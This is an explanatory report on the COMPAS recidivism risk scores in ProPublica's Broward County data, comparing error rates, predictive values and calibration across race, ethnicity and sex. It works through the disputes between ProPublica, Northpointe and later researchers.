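# Gender and group disparities in COMPAS recidivism scores, and what ranking measures of fairness say about them

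## What COMPAS scores are and what the Broward County data record

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that American courts, jails, prisons and probation agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to commit further crimes. The company Northpointe developed it in 1998. Its best-known output is a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Agencies consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise someone on probation, or which treatment programme to offer.

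COMPAS became a standard example in arguments about fair algorithms in May 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. ProPublica also released its data, so other researchers could apply other measures of fairness to the same people, compare women with men, and test how well the scores rank people against one another.

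### Who makes COMPAS and who uses it now

Northpointe now does business as equivant. The Judicial Council of California's *Master Agreement MA-202002 Amendment Number 2* (2025), which extends a pretrial software contract to October 2028, lists the contractor as "Northpointe Inc. d/b/a equivant". The company's profile uses the longer name equivant Supervision and Pretrial, and the company still sells its software as the Northpointe Suite.

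COMPAS is still widely used. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a New Mexico jail, says hundreds of jurisdictions use it, though the sources for that figure date from 2009 and 2019. Staff at the jail run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission on everyone still in custody and use the result to set a security level, so the prediction that matters to them is misconduct inside the jail. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, according to its report for fiscal year 2025, uses COMPAS in a way closer to the tool's original purpose. Staff assess each person's risk of reoffending at intake, and the result influences programme enrolment and supervision from then on.

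The vendor, equivant, also offers a newer version, COMPAS-R, which has fewer questions and computes its score by adding up points. The Broward scores date from 2013 and 2014, and findings about them may not apply to COMPAS-R because it is scored differently.

### From answers to a raw score

A full COMPAS assessment draws on 137 questions. The software groups the answers into scales, most of which describe a person's circumstances, such as unstable housing or substance abuse. A few are risk scales, which Northpointe built for prediction. The two relevant to this report are General Recidivism Risk and Violent Recidivism Risk.

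According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general scale draws mainly on prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Northpointe constructed it to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. The violent scale has five inputs, and Northpointe publishes the form of the equation:

*violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)*

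Noncompliance includes past failures under supervision. Each *w* is a weight whose size reflects how strongly that input was associated with new offences against persons in Northpointe's study data. The weights are a trade secret, as Severson points out. Outsiders know roughly which inputs are used and whether each one raises or lowers the score, but they can't fully reproduce a score.

Age strongly affects the violent risk score. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, with previous arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence. He is in the top tenth on the history of violence scale, but his violent risk score is 3. It would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. His current offence does not affect the score, because Northpointe found that a current violent offence did not help to predict later violence.

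The five inputs do not include race or sex. Sex can still affect the score at the next step, because Northpointe supplies separate comparison populations for women and men.

### From a raw score to a decile score

In one reference sample of 7,381 people, the equation's raw scores on the general scale ranged from −2.84 to 1.87, with an average of −0.29. Because such numbers mean little by themselves, Northpointe converts them to decile scores. It ranks the raw scores of a comparison population, called the norm group, from lowest to highest and divides them into ten groups of equal size, numbered 1 to 10. A new defendant's decile score is the number of the group into which their raw score would fall.

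A decile score is a rank within a norm group. Someone with a 4 has a higher raw score than about 30% of that group and a lower one than about 60%. A score of 4 does not mean a 40% chance of reoffending, and an 8 does not mean twice the risk of a 4.

Ranking also discards how far apart the raw scores are. In that same sample, deciles 5 to 9 on the general scale each span only 0.2 in raw score, while decile 10 runs from 0.60 to 1.90. So two people who both score 10 can be further apart in raw score than a person who scores 5 and a person who scores 9.

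A change of norm group can move a person from one decile to another even if every answer on the questionnaire stays the same. The 2012 version of COMPAS came with eight norm groups: male and female versions of prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of all three. Northpointe drew the underlying data from more than 30,000 assessments at sites across the United States in 2004 and 2005, and each agency picks the group that it thinks best resembles its own population. In Wisconsin, a draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* compared 17,593 community assessments and 3,546 prison assessments from 2012 and 2013 with the composite group that the state had used until then, in order to choose the best comparison group for future use.

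Northpointe acknowledges in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that a low decile score does not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence if the norm group consists of very violent people, and that a high score may go to someone who isn't dangerous if the group is mostly low-risk.

On both recidivism scales, decile scores of 1 to 4 are labeled Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. Like the deciles, the labels are relative to a norm group, so by construction roughly 40% of that group is labeled Low, 30% Medium and 30% High. In ProPublica's figures for Broward, 54% of defendants are labeled Low, so as a group they scored lower than the norm group.

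An archived May 2016 copy of ProPublica's published method describes scores of 1 to 3 as Low and 4 to 7 as Medium, which contradicts Northpointe's guide. This error probably did not affect the results, because ProPublica grouped people by score label rather than by number.

### How ProPublica built its data

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explain that they chose Broward because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, in a state with a strong open-records law. They filed a public records request with the sheriff's office and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because the county mainly used the scores to decide whether to hold or release people before trial, they discarded assessments from parole, probation and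 other stages, which left 11,757 people. Each had at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. ProPublica analysed the first two.

To find out what these people went on to do, the reporters downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the website of the county's clerk of court, and added jail and state prison records. They linked scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth. This method is crude because a clerk's typing error can break a true link or create a false one. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong, give or take 1.8 percentage points. The reporters used the sheriff's classification of race.

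In a 2009 study, Northpointe defined recidivism as an arrest that was serious enough for fingerprinting and led to a charge. Larson and colleagues interpreted this as an offence that resulted in a jail booking and took place after the crime behind the COMPAS assessment. To identify that earlier crime, they looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment. They excluded traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes that predated the assessment. They included misdemeanours, even minor ones such as driving with an expired licence. For violent recidivism, they used the FBI's list of murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

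They set the window at two years, the period for which Northpointe had designed the general scale. A "recidivist" in this data is a person with a new charge within two years of the assessment. Because this definition depends on what police and prosecutors did, someone who committed a burglary but was never charged counts as a non-recidivist, while a false charge makes someone a recidivist. This limitation applies to every number computed from the Broward data and is separate from the faults that later researchers found in the files.

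### The two samples and their base rates

ProPublica's analysis produced two samples that later studies often use. The larger includes all 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. The smaller has 6,172 people because it leaves out those with missing details about the original case, which ProPublica needed for a statistical model.

A group's base rate is the share of its members recorded as recidivist. In the larger sample, 3,251 people had a new charge, a base rate of 45.1%. The rate was 51.4% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39.4% for white defendants (966 of 2,454). The smaller sample had 2,809 recidivists, an overall base rate of 45.5%.

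The published write-up has less detail on sex. Larson and colleagues count 1,175 women and 4,997 men in the smaller sample but give no base rate for either, and say only that women had lower levels of criminality overall. Women make up 19% of that sample, so figures for them are based on far fewer people than figures for men, and figures for Black women or white women are based on fewer still.

### Measuring the errors

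To count mistakes, ProPublica had to turn a ten-point scale into a yes-or-no prediction. It treated Medium and High together as a prediction that the person would reoffend, which puts the cut-off between 4 and 5. The reason was a remark in Northpointe's guide that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The larger sample then divides like this:

| | Low (1–4) | Medium or High (5–10) | Total |
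|---|---|---|---|
| No new charge within two years | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| New charge within two years | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

Two of the four cells count mistaken predictions. In one, 1,282 people scored above the cut-off but had no new charges, and in the other, 1,216 people scored Low but were charged again. The error rates depend on which total each count is divided by.

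Dividing by the row totals, which count people by whether they reoffended, gives the error rates. The false positive rate, the share of non-recidivists who scored above the cut-off, was 32.3% (1,282 out of 3,963). The false negative rate, the share of recidivists who scored below it, was 37.4% (1,216 out of 3,251). A defendant who never reoffends might well care about the false positive rate, since it is the chance that the tool will mark someone like him as a risk. When both rates are equal across groups, the scores have error-rate balance.

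Dividing by the column totals instead gives the predictive values, which are the shares of people on each side of the cut-off whose outcomes matched the prediction. Of the 3,317 people above the cut-off, 2,035 reoffended, so the positive predictive value is 61.4%. Of the 3,897 below it, 2,681 did not reoffend, so the negative predictive value is 68.8%. These values are closer to the position of a judge, who knows the score but not yet the outcome.

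Angwin and colleagues mixed up two of these measures when they called the algorithm "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" and cited the 61% figure as support. That figure is a positive predictive value. If a coin had sorted these defendants, about 45% of the people it labeled "will reoffend" would have reoffended, because that is the base rate, so the fair comparison is 61% with 45%. A coin would get 50% on overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that came true, and COMPAS reached 65.4% on that measure (4,716 of 7,214).

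Only 20% of the people the violent scale put above the cut-off went on to commit a recorded violent crime, which Angwin and colleagues called "remarkably unreliable". That rate is a poor basis for locking somebody up, but it is about 1.7 times the average for defendants in that part of the analysis, where 736 of 6,454 people (11.4%) had a new violent charge.

All four measures depend on the cut-off. If it were raised so that only a High score counted as a prediction of reoffending, there would be fewer than 1,282 false positives, but the recidivists with Medium scores would become false negatives.

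Calibration by group doesn't require a cut-off. Scores are calibrated by group if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. For example, women with a 6 would face new charges as often as men with a 6. That shared rate could be 30% or 60%, because a decile score isn't a probability.

A score can carry the same risk in two groups even if their predictive values differ, though people often treat the two properties as interchangeable. Suppose that in both groups half of the people with a 6 reoffend and 80% of those with a 10 do. If the people above the cut-off in the first group are split evenly between 6s and 10s, the positive predictive value is 65%. If three quarters of those in the second group have a 6 and the rest have a 10, it is 57.5%. The values differ only because 10s make up a larger share of the scores above the cut-off in the first group.

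## Race and ethnicity: unequal error rates, but similar meaning for the same score

ProPublica's case against COMPAS is based on the tool's errors. At ProPublica's cut-off, the general recidivism score correctly predicted the outcome for about 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants in Broward County. But the errors were mostly false positives for Black defendants and mostly false negatives for white defendants.

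### Error rates at ProPublica's cut-off

Larson and colleagues took their method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who tested a different risk tool on 532 men in a work-release programme. Whiteacre compared each man's risk label with his outcome and counted the mistakes by race. The tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

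For COMPAS, Larson and colleagues treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and made a separate table for each race, using the larger sample of 7,214 people:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new charge, scored Low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new charge, scored Medium or High | 805 | 349 |
| New charge, scored Low | 532 | 461 |
| New charge, scored Medium or High | 1,369 | 505 |
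| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

Among people who went two years without a new charge, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored above the cut-off. Among those who did get a new charge, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored Low. The violent scale showed a similar pattern. Its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. The 63% figure is based on only 206 white defendants with a new violent charge.

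These rates are based on the risk labels people received, so a false positive counts the same whether a judge kept the person in jail or released them the next morning.

Northpointe objected that putting Medium and High together inflates the false positive rate. It does raise the rate for everybody, but the racial gap remains at a stricter cut-off. When Larson and colleagues at ProPublica counted only High scores (8 to 10) as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Their *Technical Response to Northpointe*, published in July 2016, called the disparity "starker" at this cut-off. The ratio between the two rates does rise, from about two to one to about three to one, but the difference shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

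The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp went further and rejected the two-way split altogether. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), they argue that Northpointe designed COMPAS to indicate the probability of reoffending across three risk categories, so it never makes the yes-or-no predictions that ProPublica marked as wrong. They recalculated the error rates at both cut-offs in the smaller sample and reported a somewhat different pattern, but their tables give little support to that. With only High counted as a positive, 14% of Black and 5% of white non-recidivists were rated High, and 62% of Black and 80% of white recidivists were not. All the rates changed, but both gaps were still in the direction that ProPublica had reported.

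Jeff Larson of ProPublica defended the split in an August 2016 exchange on the code-sharing site GitHub with a user called abegong (2016). Larson argued that whoever uses a score will in practice choose a threshold, and that people above it will face more consequences. This seems right for a county that uses the scores to help decide whom to hold before trial, though the threshold doesn't have to be 5.

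Two other objections concern how Broward used the tool. Northpointe pointed out that staff may have scored defendants against different norm groups, which would move the cut-off. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels Northpointe assigned, which judges would have seen. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. If so, the county may be partly to blame for any errors, but its defendants still received the scores.

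### Northpointe's reply: what a score above the cut-off predicts

Northpointe published its formal reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, in July 2016. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." A false positive rate describes people who will not reoffend. A judge can't tell in advance who those people are, but can use a predictive value.

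The two groups are close by that measure. Above the cut-off, 1,369 of the 2,174 Black defendants (63%) had a new charge, compared with 505 of the 854 white defendants (59%). Among those below the cut-off, who were labelled Low, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new charge. Northpointe calls this kind of equality predictive parity. The company also argued that the scores rank people about equally well within each race. The remaining differences are small, and they don't suggest that the labels exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, who reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label.

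ProPublica stood by its conclusions, but its general reply confused the two measures. It stated that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new charge, so the gap is smaller and the rate is higher for white defendants.

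The same reply also points out that COMPAS placed 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, although only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. ProPublica concluded that the software had flagged too many Black defendants and too few white ones. This conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off. If only High scores count, the figures from Flores and colleagues imply that COMPAS flagged 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants, while 52% of all Black defendants and 39% of all white defendants in their sample reoffended. By ProPublica's reasoning, the software would then have flagged far too few people of either race.

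In its technical response, ProPublica also relied on likelihood ratios, which divide the share of recidivists who score above the cut-off by the share of non-recidivists who do. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The table above contradicts that. A likelihood ratio multiplies a group's starting odds, which were lower for white defendants. There were 966 white recidivists and 1,488 white non-recidivists, or odds of 0.65. Multiplying by 2.23 gives about 1.45, which is a 59% chance of reoffending. Black defendants started at odds of 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.7, a 63% chance.

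Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician whom ProPublica interviewed for the reply, fairly described the dispute when he said that the system could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and still be biased from a defendant's.

### Comparing people with the same score

Because predictive values lump together everyone who scored from 5 to 10, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) compared reoffending rates at each score, using about 5,000 defendants from ProPublica's data. The four researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, published the results in *The Washington Post* as *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. Among defendants who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended. The rates were also roughly equal at the other nine scores. For both races together, they ranged from 22% at the lowest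 score to 81% at the highest.

This is calibration by group, at least approximately. In the same sample, 42% of Black non-recidivists and 22% of white non-recidivists scored 5 or more. Calibration and unequal error rates can occur together because the two groups have different base rates of recidivism.

Flores and colleagues compared the three risk labels and also found similar rates. Blomberg and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern in an earlier study of different people in the same county, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. They examined 5,575 people whom Broward's jail staff had scored in 2009, and followed some of them for a full year after release. The recidivism rates in this study are lower than those in Flores and colleagues' because the researchers had less time to observe new arrests.

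| Share with a new arrest | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, within two years (Flores and colleagues) | 35% | 56% | 75% |
| White defendants, within two years (Flores and colleagues) | 29% | 53% | 73% |
| Black defendants, within one year (Blomberg and colleagues) | 18.2% | 38.9% | 62.7% |
| White defendants, within one year (Blomberg and colleagues) | 18.8% | 38.7% | 58.5% |

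Flores and colleagues then applied a standard test for bias that psychologists use on educational and employment tests. They argue that a difference in average scores does not show bias by itself, because the groups may differ in what the test measures. The proper question for them is whether the relationship between score and outcome is the same in each group. They fitted a model of this form, with age and sex as additional inputs:

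*log-odds of a new arrest = a + b × decile + c × Black + d × (Black × decile)*

If *c* is above zero, Black defendants are arrested more often than white defendants with the same score, and if it is below zero, they are arrested less often. If *d* differs from zero, each extra point on the scale adds a different amount of risk for the two races. With age and sex in the model but no COMPAS score, Black defendants had 1.45 times white defendants' odds of a new arrest. Adding the decile score reduced this ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant, and *d* was close to zero. Each extra point raised the odds of a new arrest by 30% for either race. Chouldechova writes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that the early tests of this kind on COMPAS and a federal risk tool suggested predictive bias by gender but not by race.

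On the violent scale, the same score is less similar in meaning for Black and white defendants. Black defendants had higher rates of new violent arrests than white defendants with the same label: 13% against 9% for Low, 27% against 22% for Medium, and 47% against 38% for High. Controlling for the violent decile score, Black defendants had 1.24 times the odds of a new violent arrest. Flores and colleagues call this difference insignificant, but a standard likelihood-ratio test on their published fit statistics gives a p-value of about 0.02. That is below the usual 5% threshold but well above the 0.001 they recommend for very large samples. (They also give the sample as 3,967 people, whereas Larson and colleagues count only 3,377 Black and white defendants in the violent file.) If the difference is real, a given violent score understates the recorded risk of Black defendants relative to white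 ones.

Larson and colleagues at ProPublica also tested whether a score means the same thing for Black and white defendants. They used a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different groups reoffend while they are free. White defendants labeled High reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants labeled Low. For Black defendants the ratio was 2.99, and ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race. It reported a p-value of 0.0574 for that difference and called it "almost statistically significant". Flores and colleagues objected that the result missed even the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, despite a sample of more than 10,000 people.

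A more basic problem with reading that result as bias against Black defendants is that their rate of reoffending was already higher at Low. By the model's coefficients, Black defendants labeled Low reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of white defendants labeled Low, which makes the ratio of High to Low smaller for Black defendants. Among defendants labeled High, Black defendants still reoffended at a rate about 9% higher than white defendants.

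Corbett-Davies and colleagues think a fair score should mean the same thing regardless of race. They say most people would consider it a violation of equal treatment if a tool evened out error rates by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants. They still think the unequal errors do harm, and they suggest reducing that harm by changing what happens to people with high scores, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

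They also warn that COMPAS could still be biased in ways that this comparison can't detect, partly because the algorithm is secret and because it predicts arrests. Suppose that police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same offence. If 60% of both Black and white defendants with a score of 7 are arrested again, then a smaller share of the Black defendants have committed a new crime, and the score overstates their risk relative to white defendants. The Broward data contain no separate measure of offending, so they can't rule this out.

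Some of the dispute was about the meaning of "bias." In the GitHub exchange, abegong told Larson that ProPublica used the word for unequal false positives, while Northpointe used it for scores that systematically miss the true rate. He asked which kind of bias ProPublica was alleging, and Larson referred him to the published articles.

### What "45% more likely" means

Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely for violent crime, in a test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender.

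For the test, Larson and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no result, here whether someone scored 5 or more. The factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. For general recidivism, they fitted the model to the smaller sample of 6,172 people.

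The 45% applies to men between 25 and 45 who have no prior offences, face a felony charge and do not reoffend. According to the published coefficients, the probability that such a man scores above the cut-off is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is 45% higher. For a man of the same age with a felony charge, five prior offences and a new charge within two years, the probabilities are 62% and 73%, and the second is only 17% higher, so no single percentage fits everybody. The 77% for violence comes from the same kind of comparison, between probabilities of 9.6% and 17.0%.

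Northpointe's main objection was that ProPublica's regression was backwards because it used later crime to predict the COMPAS score, whereas COMPAS uses facts about a person to predict later crime. The company, since renamed Equivant, lists "misspecified regression models" among ProPublica's errors in *Response to ProPublica*, the page introducing its rebuttal. Flores and colleagues suspected that the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables. ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether race was associated with a higher score among people who were otherwise alike, and wasn't trying to forecast who would reoffend.

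That question can be asked even though the outcome comes after the score, just as a false positive rate can be calculated by starting from the outcome and looking back at the score. But the people being compared may not be "otherwise alike", because the general scale also draws on drug involvement, criminal associates and juvenile delinquency, and the regression includes none of these. If they differ by race among people with the same age and number of priors, the race coefficient will reflect that difference.

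Including later reoffending doesn't solve this, because it records only what happened. Two men can both go two years without a charge even though one was at much greater risk. So the regression shows that the gap in scores remains after adjusting for a few facts about each person, but it doesn't isolate an effect of race.

### Age

Age had a larger effect than race in the same regressions. If the man in the example above is white, his probability of scoring above the cut-off is 17.9%. Being under 25 raises it to 44.6%, which Larson and colleagues report as 2.5 times as likely, and being over 45 lowers it to about 5%. On the violent scale, the probability rises from 9.6% to 71% for a man under 25. ProPublica describes this as "6.4 times more likely", which here means 7.4 times as likely.

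A large age effect is expected, since both scales use age directly. Whether it is unfair to young people depends partly on whether they reoffend as often as their scores suggest. Blomberg and colleagues report that, within a year of release, the rearrest rate among people labeled High was 64.7% for ages 18 to 23, 62.9% for ages 24 to 29, 48.4% for people in their thirties and 65.6% for ages 40 and over. Among people labeled Medium, the rates were between 37% and 39% for the three younger groups and 49% for the oldest. There is no sign in these figures that the labels exaggerated the risk of the youngest defendants. If anything, Medium understated the risk of people aged 40 and over. But only 390 people labeled High had a full year of follow-up, so each age group with that label is small.

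Age also complicates the opening example in Angwin and colleagues' story. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 and had no new charges over the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and went on to commit a major theft. The reporters used the pair to illustrate racial disparity, but the two were also 23 years apart in age, and youth strongly raises COMPAS scores.

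### Hispanic defendants

The scores seem to have worked less well for Broward's Hispanic defendants, who are left out of the comparison between Black and white defendants. In *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), Hamilton used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with all others on the general scale (6,172 people) and the violent scale (4,020 people). She followed ProPublica's definitions and two-year window. She calculated reoffending rates by label, average scores, and error rates and predictive values at both cut-offs, and ran regressions like those of Flores and colleagues.

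Hispanic defendants had a general recidivism rate 20% lower than other defendants' and a violent recidivism rate 41% lower. Their scores were also lower, but a High score still predicted reoffending less accurately for them. On the general scale, 57% of Hispanic defendants labeled High reoffended, compared with 75% of other defendants labeled High. That 57% was barely above the rate for Hispanic defendants labeled Medium.

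Hamilton's regression points to the same problem. Ethnicity made no significant difference once she accounted for the score (p = 0.38), but each extra point on the scale added significantly less risk for Hispanic defendants (p = 0.015). The results were much the same when she also controlled for age, sex and prior offences.

The results for the violent scale look stranger. Only 8% of Hispanic defendants labeled Medium had a new violent charge, compared with 27% of other defendants with that label. The rate for Hispanic defendants was lower at Medium than at Low, when it should have been higher, and it was zero at scores of 7 and 10.

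Chance could easily explain some of this, because the samples are small. The general sample has only 894 people who are neither Black nor white, including defendants whom the sheriff's office listed as Asian, Native American or Other. Hamilton's percentages therefore imply that fewer than a hundred Hispanic defendants had a High general score, and the violent sample is smaller still. If ten people share a score and each has a 10% chance of a new violent charge, the chance that none of them is charged is about one in three. The lower reoffending rate among Hispanic defendants with High general scores is more credible. Blomberg and colleagues found something similar among people scored in 2009, when 46.7% of Hispanic defendants labeled High had a new arrest within a year, compared with 58.5% of white and 62.7% of Black defendants. Again, though, very few Hispanic defendants were labeled High.

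Hamilton argues that we need not choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, because COMPAS does worse for Hispanic defendants on both. This argument combines errors that have opposite effects. COMPAS rated just 14% of Hispanic recidivists High, but a recidivist whose label is too low is more likely to benefit from the mistake than to suffer from it. The comparison group also matters, because Hamilton combined Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS rated 20% of white recidivists and 38% of Black recidivists High, so the Hispanic rate is fairly close to the white one. The 57% figure is stronger evidence of unfairness, since a judge who reads High as the same warning for everyone would overestimate the risk of Hispanic defendants.

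Hamilton suspects that cultural differences explain her results, but she did not test this. She lists several limits of the study, including its use of a single county, its reliance on official records and its lack of information about how closely the defendants were supervised after release.

Courts have disagreed about how much evidence a tool needs for each group. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing if the report came with written warnings, including one that the tool may disproportionately classify minorities as high risk. That warning doesn't fit the Hispanic defendants in Broward, who scored lower than other defendants on average but whose High scores overstated their risk. Canada's Supreme Court was stricter in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about a different tool, and ruled for an Indigenous prisoner because nobody had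 validated the tool on Indigenous people.

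## Gender: equal error rates, but the same score means less risk for women

ProPublica's technical write-up also compares women with men in two short passages, which drew much less attention than its results on race. In one, Larson and colleagues estimate that 47.5% of women labeled High reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men given that label. They warn that officials may overlook this difference when interpreting scores.

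These percentages are Kaplan-Meier estimates, which use each person's record for as long as it lasts, even if that is less than two years. Larson and colleagues also left out time spent in custody. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable with rates from the fixed two-year samples.

The other passage reports that women were 19.4% more likely than men to get a higher score, after adjustment for race, age, prior offences, type of charge and later reoffending. Larson and colleagues found this surprising because women had lower levels of criminality overall. This figure comes from the same regression as the "45% more likely" result for race and, like that result, applies only to a defendant aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no later reoffending. If the defendant is white, the probability of scoring above the cut-off is 17.9% for a man and 21.3% for a woman.

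The difference reverses on the violent scale. The coefficient for women is +0.221 in the general model but −0.729 in the violent model, where the probabilities are 9.6% for the man and 4.9% for the woman. Larson and colleagues print the violent model's coefficient in a table but don't comment on it.

The sign probably changes because the two scales use different information and the regressions control for only some of it. The violent scale includes a person's history of violence, but the regression includes only the number of prior offences, so it treats three thefts and three assaults the same. If women's prior offences are less often violent, a woman will tend to have a lower violent score than a man with equally many priors, and that difference will appear in the regression's coefficient for sex. Inputs to the general scale that the regression leaves out, such as drug involvement, could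 raise a woman's general score above that of a man with the same number of priors. Confirming this would require the questionnaire answers and Northpointe's secret weights.

If women commit far fewer violent offences than men, their scores on the violent scale could be lower than men's and still overstate their risk. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the scale is lenient towards women.

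### Error rates and predictive values by sex

Larson and colleagues published error tables for Black and white defendants but not for women and men. The computer scientist Allen Downey calculated them in *Fairness by Gender*, a notebook from his course Elements of Data Science. He used the same 7,214 people and the same cut-off as ProPublica:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No new charge, scored Low | 609 | 2,072 |
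| No new charge, scored Medium or High | 288 | 994 |
| New charge, scored Low | 195 | 1,021 |
| New charge, scored Medium or High | 303 | 1,732 |
| Base rate | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| False positive rate | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| False negative rate | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 51.3% | 63.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 75.7% | 67.0% |

The false positive rates are almost identical for men and women. The false negative rates differ by two percentage points, which could easily be chance, since only 498 of the women were recidivists. Accuracy is 65.4% for both. COMPAS did well on gender by the measures that ProPublica used to criticise it on race.

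Predictive values differ much more between women and men than error rates do. About half of the women above the cut-off had a new charge, compared with nearly two thirds of the men, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Among people labeled Low, 24% of women and 33% of men had a new charge.

Within each sex, recidivists were about 1.9 times as likely as non-recidivists to score above the cut-off, so the scores were about as informative for women as for men. A woman above the cut-off was still less likely to reoffend than a man above it because women had a lower base rate of recidivism.

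ProPublica compared the share of each group rated higher risk with the share that reoffended, and the results suggest that COMPAS flagged too many women. COMPAS scored 42% of women above the cut-off, but only 36% had a new charge. For men, both figures were 47%. As with race, a different cut-off would change this result.

Some tests for unfairness don't separate unequal errors from unequal base rates. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) proposes a test of whether the four outcomes in a table like Downey's occur in the same proportions in each group. The test gave a p-value below 0.001 when applied to COMPAS and sex. But these proportions will usually differ between groups with different base rates, even if the tool has the same error rates for both. In Downey's table, 44% of women and 36% of men scored Low and had no new charge. A significant result is therefore not evidence that COMPAS makes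 more mistakes about one sex.

### Women and men with the same score

Downey also found that, at each of the ten scores, women were less likely than men to have a new charge. Women scored one to two points higher than men with the same recorded risk, so a woman with a 7 was about as likely to have a new charge as a man with a 5 or 6. Corbett-Davies and Goel, two of the researchers who had found similar rates for Black and white defendants at each score, plotted the rates by sex in 2018. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reproduces their graph.

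*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that COMPAS was right about women more often than about men at low scores, and the reverse at high scores. This follows from women reoffending less than men at each score, so it isn't separate evidence. The paper concludes that the algorithm is too harsh on women and too lenient on men. The claim about men is weaker, because it treats a decile score as a probability rather than a rank, and so expects about 50% of people with a 5 to reoffend. The data do support the conclusion that the scores are harsh on women relative to men.

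The Broward sheriff's office had evidence of this before it produced any of the scores that ProPublica studied. The office's own evaluation, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, gave these rates in 2010:

| Share with a new arrest within a year of release | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11.2% | 19.6% | 51.3% |
| Men | 19.5% | 42.2% | 62.1% |

Women labeled Medium had almost exactly the same rearrest rate as men labeled Low. The 51.3% figure is based on few women, because the sample had only 765 and many had less than a year of follow-up. The six-month rates cover more people. Within six months, 25.5% of women labeled High had a new arrest, compared with 27.6% of men labeled Medium.

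Blomberg and colleagues noticed that men had higher rearrest rates than women at every risk level. But they took the rise in rearrest rates with risk level for both sexes as a sign of accuracy, and did not discuss whether a judge should read the same risk level differently for a woman. They also mention that jail staff did not score some of the women who went to the separate female jail, so the women in this data may not be typical of all women arrested in the county.

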